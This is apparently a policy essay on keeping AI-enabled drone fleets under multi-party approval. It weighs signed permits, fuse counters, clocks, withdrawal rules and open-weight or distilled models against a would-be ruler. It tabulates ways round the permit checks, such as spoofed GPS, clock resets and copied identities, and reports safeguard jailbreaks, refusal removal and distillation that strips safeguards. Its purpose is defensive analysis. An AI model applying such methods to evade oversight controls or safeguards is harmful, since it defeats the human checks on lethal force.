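Fibre-optic drones stay in contact with their pilots through a thin glass fibre that unrolls behind them, so there is no radio signal to jam. They now make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*. Their use shows that an army will go to some trouble to keep a pilot in contact. But the cable only reaches the pilot, who may be in a cellar a few kilometres away, and a court's approval must still get there from the capital. That may depend on a satellite service. In October, Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that Starlink disruptions threatened Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones.

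The other answer is to build weapons that need less contact. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reported that Russia has equipped its long-range Geran drones to navigate by stored images of the terrain. Onboard AI can also take over near the target. The Ukrainian news agency УНН, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, describes AI that recognises targets and corrects a drone's course under jamming, but says it can't yet fully replace the operator. Some Russian designs may have gone further. Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with autonomously guided drones, and Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

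In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser, says that two zones of jamming over Kyiv block the Shahed drones that rely on GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still hit the city. None of these accounts includes a success rate for the autonomous drones. Still, an army that sees its connected drones fail while its enemy's unconnected ones get through won't readily accept a rule that every attack needs live approval from three officials.

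Jamming sometimes fails. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers credit the bombs' improved accuracy to better satellite equipment. Mukhina's *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (2026) describes 20-element antennas designed to resist jamming. A fleet could also use such equipment to receive approvals, but the fleet's designers couldn't promise that the equipment would always work.

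### Permits signed in advance

The approvers can instead decide before the drone leaves. They jointly sign a permit that specifies the area, the time window, the type of target and the drones allowed to take part. If the weapon is key-dependent, the permit also contains the key to the weights, encrypted so that only those drones' chips can read it. The drones can then operate without contact, but they have to check every limit themselves.

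| Limit in the permit | What the drone needs | How a ruler might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A reliable position | Transmit false satellite signals or load altered maps |
| Time | A reliable clock | Slow it, reset it or cut its power |
| Type of target | A model that can tell a tank from a bus | Substitute a model with different labels |
| Number of drones | An identity number that nobody can change | Copy one drone's identity into others |
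| Number of uses | A counter that only goes up | Restore the counter's earlier contents |

The closest worked-out design is for data centres. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes AI chips that run only with a valid licence. The licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the steps by which a chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip halts until it gets another licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which last about 12 days on a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second. The design could require several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two thirds of those on a list.

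A chip also has to reject a licence it has already used. In Petrie's design, it permanently stores the highest licence number it has accepted and accepts only higher ones. Ordinary memory won't do, because an attacker could copy its contents before using a licence and restore them afterwards. Petrie suggests using tiny fuses in the chip, which can't be restored once burned. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a drone had 100 and burned one for each six-hour licence, it could fly around the clock for 25 days before it needed a new chip. Longer licences would use fewer fuses but give the approvers less control.

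An allowance of clock cycles limits how long a chip can run, but not when it runs. A drone with six hours of cycles could be stored for a year and then used over the capital. Petrie recognises that owners might stockpile licences this way, and suggests that regulators demand attestation that old licences are used up before issuing more. That would work well enough for a company that wants to stay in business, but not for a ruler who needs the stockpile only once and no longer needs the regulators' goodwill when he uses it.

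### A clock and a map that the ruler can't change

A permit that expires on a particular date needs a clock. Ordinary drift hardly matters, since a quartz clock with an error of 20 parts in a million would be wrong by only about ten minutes after a year. Interference is a much bigger problem. O'Gara and colleagues note that an attacker might speed up or slow down a chip's clock by changing its temperature or disturbing its power supply. Technicians could also disconnect the battery for a week, which would leave the clock a week behind and make an expired permit valid again. A cautious design would reject all permits after a loss of power until the approvers had reset the clock.

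Many chips have no clock inside their protected area. Birkholz and colleagues describe a substitute, in which a central service regularly sends out a new number to mark time. But someone who controls these messages can keep a device from registering that time has passed, "effectively freezing time". Even if signatures prevent a ruler from forging a message, the ruler could still stop the ministry's transmitters from sending the next one.

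Satellites provide time and position, but someone with a workshop can fake ordinary GPS signals. The ministry's technicians could put a drone in a shielded hangar and transmit signals that match the border's location and the permit's date. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using satellite services that authenticate their signals, such as one offered by Europe's Galileo system. These signals are harder to fake, but someone could record real ones and replay them later, so the drone might still need a secure clock to detect the delay.

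Navigation by terrain images may be better protection against a ruler, because it is difficult to disguise a capital city as other terrain. The approvers would have to sign the maps, and the same camera would have to supply both the navigation check and the targeting software. Otherwise a technician could feed the navigation check a recording of the border. Darkness, cloud and snow would also cause the check to fail when nobody had tampered with it.

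The approvers can learn the most about a drone's position just before take-off, while it still has a link. O'Gara and colleagues describe locating chips by timing their answers to a challenge. A radio signal travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a drone's answer reaches a tower within a millisecond of the challenge, the drone can't be more than 150 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make it seem farther away, but not nearer. If its battery then lasts half an hour at 100 kilometres an hour, it can't fly more than 50 kilometres from its base. To get it to a distant capital, the ruler would have to move it by lorry, and a permit that expired within an hour would leave little time for the journey.

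### A month's supply

Suppose a permit covers 200 drones for six hours. Keeping 200 drones available around the clock takes four permits a day, or 120 for 30 days. A general at the border expects the enemy to cut communications, so the general asks the approvers to sign all 120 in advance.

Whoever stores those permits holds the approvers' veto for that month. The approvers can still refuse the general's next request, but their refusal has no effect until the stored permits run out. If a ruler takes over the general's safe on the first day, he alone has the control over the 200 drones that five people used to share.

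How bad this is depends on the details of the permits. If each one is valid only for specific drones and a specific six-hour window, the ruler has 200 drones at any moment. If the permits work on any date and in any drone, the ruler could use all 120 at once. They would cover 24,000 drones for six hours, which is more drones than the whole fleet has. Ten border units with properly dated permits would together have 2,000 drones, which might be enough to hold the capital if the area limit failed.

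Smaller, more frequent deliveries of permits help. If permits arrive on the first of each month, a ruler can wait for the delivery and break with the approvers that evening, with nearly 30 days' worth left. If the approvers instead top up the supply every day so that it never exceeds three days' worth, the ruler never has more than 12 permits. But the unit's drones would then stop working if the enemy cut the unit off for longer than three days. The approvers could also station a representative with the unit and encrypt the permits so that the general and the representative had to open each one together, though the general's soldiers would outnumber the representative.

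### Why withdrawal fails

Suppose the approvers sign a permit at noon that lets drones attack a military convoy until six. At one o'clock they learn that the vehicles are carrying refugees, and they send a signed cancellation. If jamming blocks the cancellation, or if the ministry runs the transmitters and chooses not to forward it, the drones can go on attacking until six. A drone that has received no cancellation can't determine whether the approvers never sent one or somebody stopped it.

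In Petrie's design, the approvers withdraw permission by not issuing the next permit, rather than by recalling the current one. This works without contact, but it takes effect only when the current permit expires. If the approvers change their minds at a random moment, a drone with a six-hour permit stays authorized for another three hours on average. Stored permits extend that time. The approvers could issue permit number 121 to invalidate the first 120, since the counter rejects lower numbers, but the ruler would not load it.

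The approvers can reverse the default and require the drone to receive a new signed message every ten minutes to keep going. Birkholz and colleagues mention a similar device for computers, a protected timer that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh proof that the machine is healthy. A ruler who cut the link to the approvers would then lose the drones within ten minutes, but so would an honest army if the enemy jammed its link.

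The central conflict in designing approval for a weapon out of contact is over what it should do when it receives no signal. If it carries on, a ruler can block a message withdrawing approval, but if it stops, an enemy can prevent an attack by cutting off communication. Better cryptography can't resolve this, because the weapon receives no signal in either case.

### Stopping or carrying on

If drones abandoned their attacks whenever they lost contact, and jamming cut off 60% of them before they attacked, an army would have to launch 500 to carry out 200 attacks. How a drone stops also affects what the enemy can do with it. Secret's unit could hold Russian drones in the air because they turned back predictably. If a drone landed at once, the enemy might capture it with the weights key still in its chip, unless the drone had erased the key first.

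An intermediate rule would let a drone that loses contact continue to a target a person had already chosen, but not pick a new one. Senator Schiff's 2026 bill would impose this rule on American unmanned weapons. The rule suits a bridge or a radar station better than a moving vehicle, which the drone has to find again, perhaps among similar ones. It also wouldn't stop a ruler from choosing the parliament building as the target before take-off. To prevent that, the approvers would have to sign an approval for the particular target, not just the type of target.

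### Bombers and submarines

Nuclear forces faced the same choice decades earlier. When American B-1 bombers stood on nuclear alert, crews unlocked the permissive action links (PALs) in their bombs before take-off, when communication was easy. The B-1 had no equipment for unlocking them from the cockpit, apparently to save money. A separate switch still prevented the crew from releasing the bombs until they received a second approval in flight, a short message with the code that operated the switch.

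A drone fleet could copy this. At the base, the approvers would check the attestation and release the weights key, but withhold a random release code. The drone would store only the hash of that code, so nobody could read the code out of its memory. A 12-digit code would be too short, because a computer that tested a trillion hashes a second would find it within a second. A 128-bit code would be safe, and a transmitter could repeat such a short message thousands of times, which makes it much harder to jam than a video feed. A drone that never received the code wouldn't fire. The approvers would thus keep a veto after take-off, but the final check would still be in software, so a ruler who controlled the firmware could remove it.

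The US Navy's weapons at sea had no permissive action links (PALs), partly because capture was unlikely and no foreigners had custody of them, and partly because it was hard to communicate with submarines. The radio designed to reach submarines deep under water carried about one bit a minute. At that speed, sending a 12-digit code takes about 40 minutes, and sending an ordinary 512-bit digital signature takes about eight and a half hours.

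The Navy relied on people instead. Launching a submarine's missiles required several keys, announcements over the loudspeakers and the participation of most of the crew. In effect, the quorum was on board and could refuse to launch even without radio contact. A drone has no crew, so an exemption for poor communications would leave no one to give or refuse approval.

The Navy's exemption ended when it later added a use control system to its missile submarines, apparently similar to the coded switches on bombers, although submarines were still hard to reach. Poor communications were therefore a reason to choose a different and perhaps slower kind of lock, but they didn't rule one out. A ruler who cites jamming as a reason for drones with no approval rule should have to explain why short codes, brief permits or cables wouldn't be enough.

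### A stricter rule at home

The case for letting drones act alone is strongest over a foreign battlefield and weakest in a peaceful capital, where there are mobile networks and fibre-optic cables, distances are short, and usually nobody is jamming. The approvers could therefore refuse to sign any stored permits for home territory. Every mission there would need a live quorum, and any drone that went a minute without a fresh message would have to stop.

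Under this rule, the ruler's control of the command link would also work against the ruler. Shutting down the mobile network, a common first move in a coup, would ground the drones, and so would arresting the approvers. But grounded drones couldn't defend the parliament against another armed force, so the rule is safer in a country that has kept human soldiers.

A drone needs its location to apply the right rule. It could treat every place as home unless it had good evidence that it was abroad. O'Gara and colleagues recommend similar caution with exported chips. If measurements can't rule out that a chip is in a forbidden country, the regulator can assume that it is. If the drone defaulted to the home rule, jamming its navigation would trigger that stricter rule, so a ruler trying to avoid it would have to forge a position abroad. But an enemy at the border could also impose the stricter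 rule by jamming.

"Home" is hard to define for a country that has been invaded. Ukraine fights mostly on its own territory. Kyiv is far from the front line, but it is under attack from the air and has its own jammers, so a rule that required a live link over the capital could disable the drones that protect it. The approvers could allow interceptors to attack aircraft and other drones without fresh approval, but require it for attacks on anything on the ground. That would cover much of what a defended city needs. An interceptor built to hit airborne targets might not be well suited to attacking a crowd, although a ruler could modify it.

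For ground attacks, the approvers could sign a map of the areas where the looser wartime rule applied, and changing it could require all five to agree. A ruler who wanted to add the capital would need to persuade them that the enemy was about to reach it. They might well agree if that were true, so a ruler planning a coup would have a strong motive to make it look true.

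## Whether open-weight and distilled models give rulers a way round

A ruler who can't persuade the approvers to release the weights could use a model whose weights the approvers never held. Developers publish some models as open weights, which anyone can download, run and retrain. A ruler could also train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which is called distillation and doesn't require the existing model's weights. The ruler would still need drones, chips and firmware that accept the new model, so these routes complete the omission argument only for a ruler who has those too. How useful the routes are also depends on how much AI the ruler's plan requires.

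### What each task needs

A drone needs only a small model on board to recognise targets. YOLO, a family of programs that find objects in live video, is free to download. Its smallest recent versions have fewer than three million weights, which take up about three megabytes at one byte each. Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, gave up this kind of research in 2020 because of its military uses and threat to privacy.

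Developers usually train the public versions on pictures of 80 kinds of everyday object, including people, cars and buses but not tanks. A free civilian model is therefore closer to what a ruler needs against a crowd than to what an army needs at the border. Encrypting the official model mainly protects the military capabilities that are hard to replace.

How hard it is to coordinate drones also depends on the opponent. Drone-show companies have flown more than 10,000 drones at once from a single computer, along routes fixed in advance. That works because nobody is shooting at the drones or jamming them.

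Large models help most with planning and surveillance, such as reading intercepted messages, working out who is organising a protest and changing the plan when a garrison refuses to cooperate. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion weights. Stored at one byte per weight, it fills the memory of 14 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Any state could get that many chips, though reading a whole country's messages would take far more.

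| Task | War against an equal | Holding a capital against unarmed people |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Must work under jamming and over unfamiliar ground | Short, known routes, usually with satellite signals |
| Target recognition | Camouflage, decoys and smoke, so it needs military data | People in the open, whom free models already recognise |
| Coordination | Must adapt as the enemy destroys drones | Fixed patrol areas may be enough |
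| Planning and surveillance | The best large model available is a real advantage | A large open-weight model is probably good enough |

### Three months behind, or ten

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Another open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

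Other measures give longer gaps. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts the average gap at four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. At that gap, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

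Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, found that the best open-weight model matched the cybersecurity performance of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

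The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train models on material that resembles a public test, sometimes unintentionally, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

None of these tests involves flying or choosing targets. The closest is probably one that Epoch AI ran on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which requires a model to understand how objects fit together in space. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on that test.

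Even ten months is short compared with the life of a weapon. Suppose the ministry tests each new model for a year before the official fleet can use it. A ruler who skips the testing and downloads a model three months behind the best closed ones has a general model nine months ahead of the official one. The official fleet would regain the advantage if its supplier had an unreleased model, and Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a given score privately before they publish anything.

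The gap in cybersecurity also matters because a model that is good at hacking could attack the approval software itself. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that users hadn't yet received. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions, at roughly $1,000 each. If the signers of drone firmware publish its source code, each repair could likewise reveal a flaw in every drone that hasn't installed it. The signers would do better to install each repair before publishing it.

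The approvers could use the same model to look for back doors in the ministry's code. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) accept in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that defenders benefit too. They wrote for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, and report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

### Learning from another model's answers

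To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions or pictures, saves the answers, and trains a second model to reproduce them. The answers can carry more information than an ordinary label. If a targeting model rates a vehicle as 90% likely to be a lorry, 9% a bus and 1% a tank, the second model also learns that lorries look more like buses than like tanks.

The second model learns only what is in the first model's saved answers. If some of those are refusals, the developer can leave them out. Neither an authorization requirement in the surrounding software nor the approvers' key appears in the answers.

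This is a problem for a key-dependent weapon because it has to produce readable outputs whenever it is used legitimately. Suppose the approvers release the key to 200 drones for six hours, and the ministry saves one picture a second from each drone along with the model's output. The ministry would then have 4.3 million labelled pictures. Ren and colleagues needed only 1,000 to repair most of a damaged traffic-sign network. The approvers could insist that the drones encrypt these records or never make them, but the US Senate's draft defence bill would, for good reasons, require weapons to record how they chose their targets. The approvers would therefore need to hold the key to the records as well.

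Training the second model on pictures from a border battle would prepare it poorly for use in a city, though a ruler could fill some of that gap with civilian models and images from street cameras.

The largest known distillation campaigns have targeted general-purpose language models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

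ThePrint reported that in September Anthropic named seven China-based laboratories, including Alibaba's, and said that operators linked to Alibaba had run the largest campaign. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* puts that campaign at 151 million queries.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further that month. It calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy and alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

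These accusations come from a commercial rival and a rival government, and some details of the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, who says the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to keep its monopoly. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and often legitimate, but objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms.

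Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Its account also suggests that the distiller chooses which restrictions the new model has. DeepSeek apparently asked Claude for harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. A ruler could likewise use distillation to remove safeguards against firing on a crowd and add restrictions on criticising the government.

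Companies can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts, and the three agencies suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. But distillers can also buy conversations that other customers have already had with a model, and *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as much harder to stop. A ruler in a third country may not need to distill a model at all. If Moonshot has distilled Claude into Kimi and published the result, the ruler can download it.

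### What armies have done with open models

The first well-known case involved Llama, Meta's open-weight model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early version to build ChatBIT, a tool for handling military intelligence. They retrained the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company could not enforce them on people who already had the model. Reuters also found a paper on using Llama for "intelligence policing", which is closer to what a ruler would need than most military research.

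Within days of that report, Meta allowed American defence agencies and contractors to use Llama, and Scale AI announced a version called Defense Llama. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list ChatBIT and Defense Llama as demonstrated rather than deployed. Both are meant for staff work such as planning and summarising reports.

In October 2025 Reuters described patents, research papers and purchasing notices in which Chinese military bodies and companies used DeepSeek's open-weight models. The state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself on support missions. Beihang University had filed a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions. Patents and purchasing notices show what an army wants, which may be more advanced than what it has in service.

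A later Reuters review covered more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, some of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that military researchers were using the outputs of American closed models to train small, specialised models that run locally. This evidence comes closest to the case of a drone, because a small local model needs neither a data centre nor a connection to the company that made the original. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* adds that the method sidesteps the logic of American export controls.

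Some researchers used Claude directly instead of relying on open weights or distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including state surveillance and work on conventional weapons, as summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude wrote 16 tools for suppressing Taiwan's air defences. So a closed model can be used for weapons work, but its owner can notice and cut off the user, which nobody can do with a downloaded model. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, counts this independence among the benefits of open weights, since a hospital or a company can rely on a model that its supplier can't change, an assurance the Pentagon also wanted from Anthropic.

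None of these reports describes an open-weight model choosing targets in combat without an operator, or a government using one to direct force against its own citizens.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

Developers can't require a quorum to unlock an open-weight model, because weights that need the approvers' key are no longer open. They can still train a model to refuse certain tasks, and several groups have tried to make such limits survive retraining.

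Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained language models against simulated attempts to retrain them. They reported that the safeguards held through hundreds of steps of retraining. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the tests made the protection fail, and warned developers against claiming durability based on a few attacks.

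Another approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times better than earlier methods, and the filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated subjects. They could still use dangerous information that a user supplied with the question.

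Refusals added after training remain much weaker. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the AI Security Institute's finding that people can remove these refusals in minutes and that protection against tampering is still insufficient.

Filtering training data works best when the dangerous knowledge is rare and has few civilian uses. A drone that attacks a crowd has to recognise people, but so does a car that brakes for pedestrians. Removing pictures of people from a detector's training data would make the detector useless to most of its customers.

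Even if a protection completely prevented retraining, a ruler could still train a new model. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested image models in *SOPHON* and found that retraining a protected one for a forbidden task took about as much effort as training a new one, or more. That is a large obstacle when the model cost $100 million to train, but a small one for a detector with three million weights, which a university student can train.

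### What a download doesn't include

Besides model weights, the ruler needs aircraft, cameras, chips and explosives, software that connects the model to the controls, and tests that show it works. In the scheme that divides control of a drone among several holders, an open-weight model lets the ruler bypass the court's technical office but none of the other holders. Someone who controls only the weights is therefore likely to be the first to lose their veto, at least over force against civilians.

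Testing may be the hardest part to do quietly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a weapon may perform badly even in a landscape its training covered, if nobody has tested it there. A civilian detector trained on photographs taken at eye level may have similar trouble detecting people from 100 metres directly overhead. The ruler would have to collect new pictures and try the drones somewhere, which would take time and create witnesses. A ruler who commands the official fleet already has most of the necessary equipment and test ranges. A rebellious general or a company executive has less, so open weights alone would probably help them less.

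A gated force could also defeat an ungated one. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of battles between forces that aim at each other, in which a side's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Suppose 3,000 of the official drones are near the capital and the rest are at the border. If both sides' drones are equally effective, the ruler needs 3,000 ungated drones to match them. If better data and a better model make the official drones twice as effective, the ruler needs 3,000 × √2, or about 4,240.

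The secret production line, which makes 500 drones a month and has a 20% monthly chance of discovery, would need about two and a half more months to build the extra drones. That lowers the chance that the plan stays hidden from 26% to 15%. Drones that destroy themselves when they attack fit Lanchester's model less well. If each can attack only once, a force's strength no longer grows with the square of its numbers, and the ruler would need 6,000 drones.

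A better official model can help even when the ruler has a usable one. But the official drones can't fight until three approvers have signed, and a drone battle over a city is bad for the people living there whoever wins. The advantage also has to come from combat data and integration, because a three-month lead in the underlying model won't double the drones' effectiveness for long.

### Whether to restrict open weights

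If open weights help a ruler get round the approvers, governments could try to stop companies from publishing them. According to Mozilla, which favours open models, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Such a ban would come too late to restrict target recognition. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than two million by 2025, and nobody can take back the copies people have downloaded. A ban could still matter for the next generation of large models, which a ruler might use to plan a seizure of power, run surveillance or design new weapons.

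Gomes argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative moves the risk elsewhere, because users would turn to smuggled chips, unapproved software or foreign suppliers, where nobody can watch them. Countries without their own computing power would also become more dependent on a few others. Gomes cites a 2024 survey that found only 30 countries host public cloud centres with AI chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

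Most of Gomes's evidence of evasion is about chips. In one case, a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips into forbidden markets. This is weaker evidence about weights, though weights are easier to smuggle.

The argument about concentration applies to coups, because restricting models could create the exclusive access that worries Forethought. If the law reserved the best models for three companies and the defence ministry, and a ruler took control of those companies, courts and journalists would have no comparable model for checking firmware or searching procurement records. Open weights would give them one a few months behind the ruler's.

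Open-weight models wouldn't give the court drones, so a model that both sides can download is worth more to the side with the weapons, at least on the day of a coup. It may be worth more to the approvers in the years before, when their main job is to notice what the ruler is preparing. The strongest case for restriction therefore covers only large models with unusual abilities in weapons design or hacking, not the small models that a drone would carry.

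Whether open-weight models stay available depends largely on China, whose companies make the leading ones. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. If China adopts it in that form, a ruler elsewhere could still download models like Kimi, but Beijing could legally hold back a particular release.

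## Whether rulers can bind themselves

A ruler with drones, chips and a downloaded model can get round the approvers, so a promise not to do so needs more support than the ruler's word. A head of government who isn't planning a coup may want the generals, the opposition and neighbouring states to know that. The leader could offer an authorization requirement on 20,000 drones as evidence, but also commands the engineers who could remove it. This is the commitment problem, in which other people have little reason to rely on a promise that its maker could later break and benefit from breaking. Even a sincere promise is therefore nearly useless to the ruler who makes it.

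### The kidnapper and the house buyer

Thomas Schelling described an extreme case in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A kidnapper would like to let a prisoner go, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to tell the police. But a freed prisoner would have every reason to talk, so the kidnapper can't accept the promise. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper can respond with blackmail if the prisoner breaks the promise.

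Giving up a freedom can also win a bargain. In another of Schelling's examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. With the forfeit, any higher price would cost the buyer more than the house is worth, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

Schelling also saw that the seller can find the third person and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. Bets with many people would be harder to undo. A ruler who hands key shares to five approvers has made a similar arrangement and can later offer them money or jobs for their consent.

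Concern for reputation keeps some promises without any such device. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, explain why kings couldn't rely on it. A king who wanted to borrow again next year had a reason to repay this year's loan, but a king who might lose his throne in a war cared much less about next year. Suppose a ruler gains 6 today by breaking a promise but loses benefits worth 10 next year. A ruler with a 90% chance of still being in office then expects to lose 9, and keeps the promise. If a crisis cuts that chance to 40%, the expected loss falls to 4, and the ruler breaks the promise.

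### What England's kings gained from a short leash

North and Weingast's example is England before and after 1688. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders then received no interest for several years and weren't repaid until 1628, three years after James died.

In the revolution of 1688, James II lost the throne, and Parliament gave it to William III and Mary II on stricter terms. The king could no longer raise taxes, change the terms of a loan or dismiss inconvenient judges on his own. North and Weingast give two reasons why the new terms lasted. Opponents of the Crown had already removed two kings, so the threat to remove a third was believable. Parliament also agreed to fund the government properly, which gave William the money for a major war against France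 and less reason to break the terms.

The government owed about £1 million in 1688 and nearly £17 million in 1697. It paid 14% interest on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, between 6% and 8% by the end of that decade, and 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast conclude that lenders trusted a king who couldn't change the terms alone.

The main criticism is that those interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability, as Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*. The rates also moved with Dutch rates, and Britain didn't borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, calls the English Bill of Rights of 1689 insignificant and contrasts North and Weingast's account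 with Friedrich Hayek's view that the changes only summed up what already existed.

In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), Gary Cox replies that the revolution did matter, but mainly for the king's promise to respect Parliament's rights, which people had doubted more than his promise to respect their property. To secure its rights, Parliament granted taxes for short periods. Earlier kings had received the customs revenue for life, but Parliament gave it to William for six months, then for another six, then for one year, four years and five.

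Cox measured how much of a king's income Parliament could threaten to withhold. William's income averaged £2.90 million a year, of which about £0.69 million was permanent, so Parliament could cut off £2.21 million within a year. Discounted by 10% for that year's wait, the threat was worth £2.01 million, or 69% of his income, compared with 7% for James II.

The Crown got far more money in return. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, and were more than twice that by 1695 and three times that by 1700. The war with France explains some of this, although England had also fought two wars against the Dutch in the earlier period. If Cox and the critics are both right, the people who could restrain William rewarded him within a few years, while distant lenders took decades to respond. A ruler who accepts an approval rule on drones might likewise convince the approvers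 that the rule is binding long before convincing anyone abroad.

### Captains who can depose their leader

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, explains why even a dictator might want people who can remove him. A leader wins power with the help of captains and promises to pay them afterwards. Once his rivals are gone, he would rather keep the money, and captains who expect this won't fight for him.

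In Myerson's numerical example, a leader collects 90 a year and faces a challenger every five years on average. (The model doesn't name its unit of time, but a year is convenient.) Fighting a battle costs each captain 5. When every leader is free to choose the size of his force, each ends up with 30 captains and pays each of them 2.5 a year, leaving himself 15 of the 90. After allowing for interest and the risk of defeat, the value to the leader of keeping his word is

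(90 − 75) / (0.05 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 100

Here 0.05 is the interest rate, 0.2 is the yearly rate of challenges, and 0.5 is the chance of winning each battle. If the leader cheats, he keeps all 90 a year until the next challenger arrives, then loses because nobody fights for him. Cheating is therefore worth 90 / (0.05 + 0.2), or 360. The captains' threat to stay at home next time is too weak to deter him, so none of them would believe his promise to pay. A leader who wants an army has to let his captains depose him as soon as he cheats one of them, because cheating is then worth nothing and he is better off paying.

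The captains also need to know when the leader has cheated one of them, so in Myerson's account they meet regularly at court, where one captain's unexpected absence can warn the rest. The approvers of a drone fleet could easily copy this by meeting in person every week, which would make an arrest or a private deal harder to hide from the others.

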